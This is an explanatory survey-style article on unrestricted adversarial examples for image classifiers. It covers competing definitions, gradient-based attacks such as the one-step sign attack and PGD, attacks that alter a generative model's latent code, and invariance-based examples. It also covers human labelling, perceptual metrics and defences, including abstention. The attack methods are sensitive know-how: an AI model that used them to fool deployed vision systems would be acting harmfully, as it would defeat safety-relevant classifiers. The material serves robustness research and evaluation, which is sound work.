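# Unrestricted adversarial examples: images that fool classifiers without staying within a small pixel distance

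## What an unrestricted adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or chosen so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while people still label it correctly. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "stop sign". In the best-known kind of attack, someone starts with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes its pixels by amounts too small to notice. Unrestricted adversarial examples have no such limit on pixel changes. The attacker may recolour the photograph, warp it, or use a generative model (a network that produces images) to make a new picture from scratch, as long as people still label the result correctly and the classifier does not.

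Szegedy and colleagues reported the small-change attack on deep networks in 2013, and many papers on attacks and defences followed. Two groups introduced the name "unrestricted adversarial example" at about the same time in 2018. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) used it for a proposed public contest, and *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) used it for images generated by a neural network. Both groups objected that defenders were working almost entirely on small changes, which are only one of the things an attacker can try.

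### Images, classifiers and gradients

A colour photograph on a computer is a list of numbers, three per pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full). A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. *Structural Approaches to Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and Simoncelli, 2005) describes such a list as a vector, which makes each image a point in a space. Any two images of the same size have a distance between them in that space, and much of the argument over restricted and unrestricted attacks is about how much that distance matters.

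Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which pass the image through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters (grids of weights learned in training) over the output of the layer below and computes a response for each filter at each position. A layer with 512 filters and a 14 × 14 grid of positions produces 196 lists of 512 numbers. Each list is an activation vector, which contains the outputs of all the layer's neurons at one position. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. The class with the largest number is the classifier's answer. Researchers call that number the classifier's confidence, although predictions made with a confidence of 0.99 may well be right less than 99% of the time.

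Training needs a loss, a number that is small when the correct class gets a high score. The gradient of the loss is the list of its rates of change. To train the network, a programmer computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same calculation to find the gradient with respect to the pixels. The result is 150,528 numbers, one for each value in the photograph, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose.

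### The norm-bounded attack

An attack needs some limit on how far the new image may stray, and the usual choice is an ℓp norm of the change. Two of these norms matter most. For a change η with entries η₁ to ηₙ,

$$\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\eta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \eta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. Current papers still define adversarial examples using such norms. *SDM* (2026) defines one as an image x′ for which the class with the highest score differs from the true label y, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. A common ε for photographs is 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may move each value up or down by at most four levels.

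It is odd that so little is enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained it with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Push each of the n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the total grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The ℓ∞ norm of the push stays at ε however many inputs there are, while the effect keeps growing with n. For the 224 × 224 photograph and ε = 4/255, the total moves by about 2,361 times the average weight. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them, and built a one-step attack on it: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keep only the signs, and add ε times those signs to the image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of their networks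 got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. (They used ε = 0.25 there, which is large, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white and stay readable.)

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each round as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))\right),$$

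where L is the loss, θ the network's weights, α the step size, S the set of allowed changes and Π the operation that returns the image to the nearest allowed point. With an ℓ∞ limit the return is simple arithmetic. Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.500, the limit is 4/255 (about 0.0157) and the step is 1/255. Four steps upward bring the value to 0.5157. A fifth would bring it to 0.5196, and the projection puts it back at 0.5157.

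PGD might of course miss a worse image elsewhere in the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. That is decent evidence that gradient-following attacks will not do much better *inside the region*, and it justified using PGD for defence as well. Their version of adversarial training solves

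$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum by attacking each training image. The outer minimum is normal training on the attacked images with their correct labels. Against the strongest attacks tried, the resulting MNIST network labelled more than 89% of images correctly. The figure was 46% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

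According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images and requires extra computation to generate attacks throughout training. Even so, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) counts it among the most widely used defences. Its main weakness against unrestricted adversarial examples is that a low adversarial loss guarantees low loss only for changes in S, a small box around each photograph. Mądry and colleagues knew this and left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to future work.

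### Brightening a photograph

It is easy to leave the box without doing anything dramatic. Take the 224 × 224 photograph of a dog and add 0.1 to every value. The largest single change is 0.1, so the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1, more than six times the limit of 4/255. The ℓ2 distance is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528 \times 0.1^2} \approx 38.8.$$

For comparison, changing every value by 4/255, the most the ℓ∞ limit allows, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1. The brightened photograph is far outside the limits of a norm-bounded attack by either measure, but a viewer still sees the same dog in slightly stronger light.

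Pixel values cannot exceed the top of the scale, so attack code clips them, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. A value of 0.95 would become 1.0 instead of 1.05. The figure of 38.8 is therefore exact for a photograph with no value above 0.9 and an upper bound for any other. The brightened photograph is an adversarial example only if the classifier misclassifies it.

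If we instead leave the brightness alone and paint a white square of 22 × 22 pixels black, the ℓ2 distance is about 38.1, nearly the same as before, but the square covers less than 1% of the picture. If the subject was a distant white bird, the bird may be gone. So a change that nobody cares about and a change that removes the thing the label refers to can have nearly the same distance. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that a slight rotation or shift is almost invisible but produces a large ℓp distance, while removing a few important edges can alter what people see at a small one. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that closeness in these norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

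Norm-bounded attacks are still useful. A change within a limit of 4/255 is so small that it will almost never turn a picture of a dog into a picture of something else. But the limit also excludes larger changes after which the picture would still show a dog.

### Three definitions that disagree

Once the pixel limit goes, something has to replace it, and researchers have not agreed on what.

In the contest proposed by Brown and colleagues, an attack succeeds if every human judge agrees that the image is unambiguously of class A and the model assigns it to class B with high confidence. The model may also abstain, which does not count as a mistake. The attacker may obtain the image by any method, and the proposal's examples include small pixel changes, rotations, and trying photographs until the model misclassifies one.

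Song and colleagues give a formal version. Let o be an oracle that returns the label people would give, O the set of images on which it is defined, and f the classifier. An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

Their definition of a norm-bounded adversarial example adds that x must lie within ε of some test image that has the same true label and that the classifier labels correctly. Every norm-bounded adversarial example is therefore also an unrestricted one. The group's own images were entirely synthetic, and people often use "unrestricted" for that kind alone, but the definition is much broader.

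The third definition is the strictest. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on people, start from an original x that has exactly one correct label and that the classifier gets right. A transformation, one that no pixel-space ℓp limit characterises, turns x into x′. Then three conditions must hold:

- The label that most annotators give x′ is the label that most give x.
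- The classifier gives x′ a different label from the one people give it.
- The average human rating of how modified x′ looks differs from the average for originals by no more than a tolerance Δ, which the group sets at 0.2 in its own study.

The table shows how all three differ on the same pictures, assuming that the classifier is wrong and confident each time and that judges agree on the content.

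| Picture | Brown and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with no value changed by more than 4/255, made under that limit | counts | counts | does not count |
| Photograph brightened by 0.1 that passes for an original | counts | counts | counts, if the classifier got the original right |
| Photograph of a dog, recoloured bright green | counts | unclear | does not count |
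| Handwritten digit that a generative model drew from scratch | counts | counts | outside the definition |
| Untouched photograph that the classifier simply gets wrong | counts | counts | does not count |

The green dog is "unclear" because it may fall outside the set O. Song and colleagues say O should represent all images that look realistic to people, and a bright green dog arguably does not. In their experiments, they left this judgment to the annotators, who could press an "N/A" button if an image did not seem legitimate or did not belong to any class.

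One argument for excluding visibly edited images is that an attack usually has to get past people as well as software. If an operator can see at a glance that a picture has been tampered with, the attack may achieve nothing. This argument applies only when an operator sees the picture and would object to the tampering. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and needs to evade an automatic copyright filter. The streamer can crop the video or film it off a television screen, and viewers notice but don't care because they want to watch the fight. Song and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a stop sign is manufactured from scratch to mislead a car. Its typeface and size can differ from the usual ones as long as drivers still read it as a stop sign.

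A better way to put the disagreement is that the definitions describe attackers in different situations. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation*: the attacker receives an image and must change it undetectably.
- *Content-preserving perturbation*: the attacker receives an image and may change it in any way that keeps its content, so a picture of a particular person must clearly remain a picture of that person.
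- *Non-suspicious input*: any image will do if it would look like a real input to a person.
- *Content-constrained input*: any image will do if it shows the right sort of thing, for example some cat or other.
- *Unconstrained input*: anything at all.

A norm limit is a rough substitute for the undetectable case. Brown's rule is close to the content-constrained one, and Song's adds a demand for realism to it. Fazlija's combines preserved content with an unsuspicious look. Research began with the two perturbation settings and has only recently extended to non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey that formalises the list. On this reading imperceptibility is a fact about what the attacker has to get away with. It seems odd to build it into the definition of the classifier's error, since a car that misreads a sign has misread it whether or not the sign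 looks doctored. For a study of whether attacks look natural, on the other hand, it is exactly the right condition. (As written, the condition averages ratings over images drawn from a source collection, so it is easier to apply to an attack as a whole than to one picture.)

Whether there must be an original image is a less fundamental question. Fazlija and colleagues leave out images made from scratch "for simplicity", because two of their conditions compare x′ with an original x. Others take a middle position, in which there is an original but it fixes only the meaning, and the pixels can be entirely new. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) say in their survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, that an unrestricted attack *replaces* a natural image with a generated one that means the same to people, though they note that usage varies. *Concept-based Adversarial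 Attack* (2025) likewise requires the result to stay faithful to the meaning of the original.

An unrestricted attack can still have a numerical limit. Many recent attacks alter a latent code, the vector of numbers from which a generative model produces an image, and keep the change small. Fazlija and colleagues count these attacks as unrestricted because a small change in the code can still alter the pixels a great deal.

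### Who supplies the true label

To say that a classifier is wrong, one needs to know the right answer. A norm-bounded attack makes a tiny change to a dataset image that people have already labelled, so the attacked image keeps the original's label. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training in these terms, as learning from "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points."

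Without a limit on pixel distance, there may be no nearby original image to copy the correct label from. A generative model meant to draw a 3 may produce something that looks like an 8. If the classifier labels it "8", the classifier is right and the attack has failed. Counting that image as a success would measure the generator's mistakes. This is why Brown and colleagues require human judges for every submitted image. Adversarial training against such attacks is also harder to set up, because the training loop needs a correct label for every image it generates and can no longer copy that label from a nearby original.

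Labeling images with human judges requires a rule for how many must agree. Song and colleagues showed each image to five paid workers and took the majority vote. As a check, they ran the same procedure on ordinary MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels. This suggests the procedure is reliable for clean digits, but adversarial images can be harder to read. If the workers split three to two on a digit, it counts under the majority rule but not in Brown's contest, which requires unanimity, so success rates under the two rules are not comparable, even for the same set of images.

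### What the attacker knows, and how researchers keep score

The target classifier is the model under attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and either queries the target or uses a substitute model. NIST divides query attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker receives confidence scores or logits, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker receives only the final label. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or borrows a substitute model, uses full access to it to make adversarial examples, and submits them to the target, which they often fool too. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the target, such as its architecture but not its weights.

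An attack can also be targeted or untargeted. Given an image of a cat, a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a wrong label chosen in advance, such as "dog", while an untargeted attack succeeds if it outputs any label other than "cat". Targeted attacks are harder, and that alone usually lowers their success rates.

Two figures recur in the experiments. The attack success rate is the share of attempted images that the target classifier gets wrong. Remaining accuracy is the share of attacked images that it still labels correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The two add up to 100% when they cover the same images, but they often cover different ones. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, and an attacker alters only those 800 and gets 600 of them misclassified. The success rate is 600 out of 800, or 75%, while accuracy over the full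 test set is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Leaving out the photographs that the classifier already got wrong is fairer to the defender, since the attacker could otherwise count them as successes without changing anything. Fazlija and colleagues give this as one reason for requiring a correct answer on the original.

With generated images, the success rate can measure how people label the images rather than how often the classifier is wrong. In one experiment, Song and colleagues kept only images that the target classifier had already misclassified. The success rate was the share of these images in which people saw the intended digit.

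### What SSIM, LPIPS and FID compute

Asking people is slow and expensive, and many papers report automated measures in place of human ratings or next to them. Three are common.

Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced SSIM, the structural similarity index, in *Image Quality Assessment* (2004). It compares two images patch by patch on mean brightness, contrast (the standard deviation of the values) and structure (how well the patterns match once brightness and contrast are factored out). A patch's score is the product of the three, and the image's score is the average over patches. Identical images score 1. Wang and colleagues damaged a photograph of a boat in several ways, keeping each version equally far from the original in mean squared pixel error. The version with a uniform shift in brightness scored 0.99, and the blurred version scored 0.71.

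Their shift was a little over half the size of the 0.1 in the example above, which also lowers SSIM only slightly, except in dark patches. Adding a constant doesn't change contrast or structure, so it affects only the brightness term. For a patch whose mean goes from μ to μ′, that term is roughly 2μμ′/(μ² + μ′²). A patch that goes from 0.4 to 0.5 scores about 0.98, but a dark patch that goes from 0.05 to 0.15 scores about 0.6, so a night-time photograph would score poorly after the same edit.

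LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, measures distance inside a neural network instead. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, define it as

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(A,B)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\sum_{c} w_{lc}^2\,(a_{lpc}-b_{lpc})^2.$$

We pass both images through the same network. At each layer l and position p, we scale the two activation vectors to length one, giving a for image A and b for image B, and subtract one from the other. The weights w make some channels c (the entries of these vectors) count more than others. We then square and sum the differences, average over the layer's N_l positions and add up the layers to get the distance, which is 0 for identical images. The weights come from human judgements in which people saw a small patch and two distorted copies, and picked the copy that was closer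 to the patch.

On six such test sets, people were 73.9% consistent with one another, where guessing would give 50%. Networks with no tuning on these judgements agreed with people 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, against 63.2% for ℓ2 distance and 63.1% for SSIM. The gain is real but smaller than the popularity of LPIPS might suggest. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a distance of this type, instead of an ℓp norm, to limit the attacker. This is awkward because the distance is computed by the same kind of model that the attack is meant to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues had raised the problem years earlier for network features in general, pointing out that adversarial examples show that two images can look identical to people and still be far apart inside a network.

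SSIM and LPIPS both need an original to compare with. FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, does not, because it compares two collections and not two images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it to grade image generators. One feeds a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and summarises the features of each set by their mean m and covariance C. With the subscript r for the real set and g for the generated one, the squared distance between the two summaries is

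$$\|m_r-m_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(C_r+C_g-2(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A low FID means that the two sets have similar statistics, so FID can be used for pictures drawn from scratch, but it can't be used to assess any single picture. A generator that drew perfectly realistic 8s whenever the attacker asked for 3s, and vice versa, could still score very well.

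## Theoretical arguments about removing the norm limit

A defence trained under a norm limit is meant to resist changes within a small region around each photograph. How useful this is depends on what attackers do in practice, and on whether a defender can start with a small region and then enlarge it.

### Who would keep to the limit?

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules in all of them, with the attacker starting from a random image in the dataset and making a norm-bounded change. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, so the group looked for a real product or service where attackers would need to make undetectable changes, but found no compelling example. A subtle attack often has advantages, such as being easier to deny, but an attacker who can't manage that will usually use a cruder method.

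Someone could alter a stop sign very slightly to make self-driving cars misread it, but putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver who wants to avoid traffic-camera fines also gains little from subtly altering a number plate, because a misreading may only send the picture to a human reviewer. Clear sprays that overexpose the photograph are meant to stop the reviewer from reading the plate too. Spammers who put their advertisements in images draw them from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

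An attacker may be able to fool a classifier without altering any images, by submitting ordinary ones until it gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defences make it easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary images. If a defence raises that rate from 5% to 13%, for example, the attacker needs about 8 tries on average instead of 20.

The group also tried two crude attacks on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. Changing only background pixels, away from the digit's strokes, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle usually fooled the network within a few tries (median six), without access to its weights. People can still read the digits in both cases.

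Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a classifier that misclassifies a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed on this point, arguing that volume is mostly irrelevant and that a defender should ask whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. For example, the one-step gradient attack can reach only an extremely small set of images, yet it finds errors very reliably.

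Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are sketches. The examples can't show that no attacker will ever need an undetectable change, but they do shift the burden of proof to researchers who present a norm-bounded defence as a security measure. Those researchers ought to name the attacker their defence would stop.

### The case for starting with norms

Defenders of the norm limit mostly concede that it is unrealistic. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls it "highly limited" but argues that any claim of security needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no restrictions could paste in a different picture. A norm limit is precise enough for others to test the claim and refute it.

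Besides testing security, norm-bounded attacks can be useful for probing worst-case behaviour, even if no real attacker would use them. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million such trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

The main argument for studying norm-bounded attacks is that a classifier that fails against them will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. This nearly follows from the broader definitions of an unrestricted adversarial example, which include every norm-bounded one. It is not certain because some real attackers have less power than the norm model gives them. For example, someone who holds a printed sign in front of a camera cannot set each pixel separately. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues,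 2023) acknowledges the objection that the norm model is too generous to the attacker as well as too strict, but still defends ℓp robustness as a minimal requirement where security matters.

Even if norm robustness is a minimal requirement, it may not be a first step, since progress on a first step should carry over to other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm-bounded problem as a toy problem whose solution would generalise. But the best solutions optimised the norm-bounded score directly, and as of 2018 they did not seem to help against other kinds of attack.

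A defender who responded by raising ε until the region included the larger edits too would face a fairly deep problem.

### Small changes that alter the true label

The brightened photograph of a dog in the previous section is about 38.8 from the original in ℓ2 distance. In an example from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes an ImageNet photograph by only 19. A classifier whose output stays the same for every change up to 38.8 will give the brightened dog the same label as the original, but it must also give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch.

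The altered goldfinch photograph would then be an invariance-based adversarial example, a term from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018). An invariance attack changes an image's true label while the classifier's answer stays the same, which is the reverse of the usual attack. The extreme case is a classifier that gives every image the same answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a classifier is useless but perfectly robust to the usual attack, because no change to a correctly labelled image can alter its answer.

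Tramèr and colleagues turn this into a general tradeoff. As before, o returns people's label, and here it returns ⊥ for an image that people cannot assign to any class. For an image x with true label y, the smallest change that turns it into another class has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : o(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}.$$

The argument assumes that the distance is misaligned with human judgement around x, meaning that some image of another class is closer to x than some image of x's own class is. Now suppose a defender makes the classifier constant within ε of x.

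- If ε is larger than ε\*(x), the region contains an image of another class, and the classifier must get it wrong.
- If ε is at most ε\*(x), there are images of x's own class outside the region, and the classifier may get those wrong.

A large ε forces an error, but a small one only leaves errors possible. The result therefore shows that training a classifier to keep its output constant within a fixed distance can't be what makes it perfect. It doesn't show that every classifier must fail in one of the two ways, and a perfect classifier would fail in neither.

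A better distance would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a fully aligned one is as hard as solving the classification task. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest example. This limits what a defender can expect from learned measures such as LPIPS. Mangal and colleagues also hold that nobody can formalise semantic similarity, and they count this as a reason to *keep* ℓp norms. Both groups seem to me to be right about the difficulty, which supports using norms with a small ε as a test but counts against trying to reach unrestricted robustness by increasing ε.

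#### The MNIST experiment

To find out whether real defences had this problem, Tramèr and colleagues needed digits whose true label had changed within the norm limit. Their program took a test digit and searched the training images of other classes for the closest match, rotating and shifting those images slightly. It then made the test digit as similar to that match as the limit allowed. The program made 100 images for each limit, and one of the researchers made 50 more by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label that differed from the original.

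With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, 21% of the automatic attacks succeeded. At 0.4, 37% of the automatic attacks and 88% of the images made by hand succeeded. A third version, which limited the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm) instead of the size of each change, succeeded 55% of the time and changed about 26 pixels on average.

The group then compared the networks' answers with the new labels for the images whose human labels had changed. All the networks in the table below agreed with people on 99% of clean digits.

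| Limit on the change | Undefended network | Network trained with PGD at 0.3 | Binary-ABS, another defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per pixel | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 per pixel | 51% | 16% | 8% |
| Few changed pixels (ℓ0) | 80% | 56% | 47% |

The first row is the fairest test of the PGD network, because the other two go beyond the limit it was trained for. The sets are small, but the defended networks do worse than the undefended one in every row. When the group trained a series of networks with PGD, those trained with larger ε agreed less with people. Even networks trained with ε below 0.1 were more vulnerable than an undefended network, which does not follow from the theoretical argument alone.

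Their most striking case is a defence with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter the network's answer. The proof covered 87% of test digits at a limit of 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic images at that limit, the network gave the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the network would keep its answer, even when an image had changed enough for people to give a different one.

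#### Why a network can be too robust and still score well

Tramèr and colleagues use a toy dataset to explain why such networks do so well on ordinary test digits. One feature, equal to +½ or −½, fixes the true label. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, has almost nothing to do with the label in general but matches it in nearly all the curated data that researchers train and test on. A classifier that uses only the second feature gets high accuracy on this data and tolerates any change below 1, even though a change of ½ can flip the true label. MNIST seems to contain features like this. The number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in the dataset and is robust to changes of 0.4 per pixel, but it is a poor guide to whether a digit in general is an 8.

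This suggests training on more varied data, so that the accidental features stop working. When the group tried this with rotated and shifted digits, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with a large ε still did worse than an undefended one. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* had instead proposed a training loss that penalises a network for leaving class information in the parts of its representation that the final decision ignores. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), no existing method improved robustness to invariance attacks while preserving robustness to the usual ones.

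#### Photographs

A limit of 0.4 is about 25 times the 4/255 common for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at large limits. They did not run the human experiment on photographs, but they cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) finds that some attacked images in the standard norm-bounded benchmark on CIFAR-10 also no longer show what their labels say, so part of the gap between networks and a perfect score comes from the benchmark itself. Progress towards human-level robustness therefore looks better than the raw scores imply. However, the human study had only three participants, and the paper estimates that reaching human performance by scaling up current methods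 would take an impractical amount of compute.

Without a norm limit, the distinction between ordinary and invariance-based adversarial examples largely disappears. Suppose a classifier calls a picture of a cat a dog. Compared with a cat photograph that the classifier gets right, the picture is an ordinary adversarial example, because the answer changed and the true label did not. Compared with a dog photograph that the classifier gets right, it is an invariance-based one, because the true label changed and the answer did not. Jacobsen and colleagues made this point in the 2018 paper and supported it with an experiment on ImageNet. Using a network that could run backwards, they combined the logits of one image with the remaining internal information of another. The result looked like the second image but produced exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. A gradient-based version gave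 similar results on an ordinary network. Excessive invariance is therefore not only a side effect of norm-bounded training.

### Errors on and off the manifold

The tradeoff arises because the same fixed distance applies to every image and every direction of change. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) propose letting the required robustness vary across the input space depending on the data distribution, which requires the defender to know something about that distribution.

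*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) assumes that realistic images lie on a manifold, a surface within the space of all possible images that has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An image with random pixel values almost never lies on this surface. An adversarial example can lie off the surface or on it, and one that lies on it is a realistic image that the classifier gets wrong.

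To attack on the manifold, they search over latent codes instead of pixels. An encoder turns the photograph into a code z, a decoder called dec turns codes back into images, and the attacker looks for a small change ζ to the code that raises the classifier's loss L:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta.$$

The new image counts only if the original class y is still its most probable class under the true data distribution. This excludes images whose true label has changed.

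To study a case where they knew the manifold exactly, the researchers made a dataset called FONTS by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. The usual pixel attack moved images off the manifold almost at right angles to it, and the nearest realistic image to an attacked letter was almost always the original letter. Adversarial examples also existed on the manifold, though they were harder to find, and they looked like plausible variations of the letter.

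As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell. But the success rate of the pixel attack hardly changed unless the network had adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new images from the same source correctly. If so, part of the problem of unrestricted adversarial examples is ordinary accuracy, and more data should help.

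I think this is right about the trend but understates the security risk. Test error measures how often a model makes mistakes, but an attacker needs to find only one. Gilmer and colleagues cite a synthetic task on which an attacker reliably found errors in a model whose test error was below one in 100 million.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the manifold of real photographs. For the other datasets, Stutz and colleagues had to approximate it with a separate generative model for each class, and the results weakened as the approximation got worse. On-manifold adversarial training improved accuracy greatly on FONTS, less on handwritten characters and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, most of the supposedly on-manifold images did not look very realistic. An image on a generative model's manifold may not lie on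 the real one.

It is also unclear which images the data manifold should include. A slightly blue-tinted photograph of a dog may look realistic and still be unlike anything in the training set, so calling it "off-manifold" could mean either that it looks unrealistic or that the training set was narrow.

A defender can seek robustness to specified natural variations rather than across the whole manifold. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training against a model G(x, δ) that varies one aspect of an image x, such as its weather, contrast or background colour, as δ changes. These variations can be large in pixel distance. The method assumes that G never changes the true label, and it covers only variations that someone has thought to model or learn.

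### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, do not require test inputs to resemble the training data in any way. In return, the classifier may abstain, as in Brown and colleagues' contest, and it receives a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding where to abstain.

Let P be the distribution of the training inputs and Q that of the test inputs, which can be anything. The learner produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to label. If f gives the true labels, the two quantities to keep small are

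$$\mathrm{rej}_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{err}_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x)\text{ and }x\in S].$$

The first is the share of normal inputs that the classifier refuses, and the second is the share of test inputs that it accepts and gets wrong. Refusals are counted on P because no useful limit on refusals under Q is possible in general. If every test input is unlike anything in training, refusing them all may be the only sensible policy. The limit on P prevents the learner from achieving zero errors by refusing everything.

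A classifier must be able to abstain because its training data may provide no information about distant inputs. It also needs unlabelled test data to detect some attacks. Suppose an attacker finds one image that the classifier gets wrong and submits thousands of near copies. Each copy looks normal by itself, so a rule fixed in advance that accepts one will accept them all. The attack can be detected only by examining the test images together and noticing that unusually many are nearly identical.

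The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train h on the labelled data.
2. Search the same family of classifiers for a rival that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, counting only inputs not yet refused.
3. If there is one, refuse every input on which the two disagree, and search again.
4. Stop when no such rival is left.

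The search takes at most 1/ε rounds. The theory assumes that the true rule f belongs to the family and that the training labels are correct, so f is a possible rival. When the search stops, f can disagree with h on at most a fraction ε of the batch, so h makes at most that many errors among the inputs it accepts. Because the algorithm never refuses a training input, it will rarely refuse new inputs from P.

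With n training and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{err}_Q\le 2\varepsilon^*,\qquad \mathrm{rej}_P\le\varepsilon^*,\qquad \varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here ε\* is the bound and is unrelated to Tramèr's ε\*(x). The family's VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination. A related theorem covers an attacker who knows h and the training data and can choose any test batch, but it bounds errors only on that batch.

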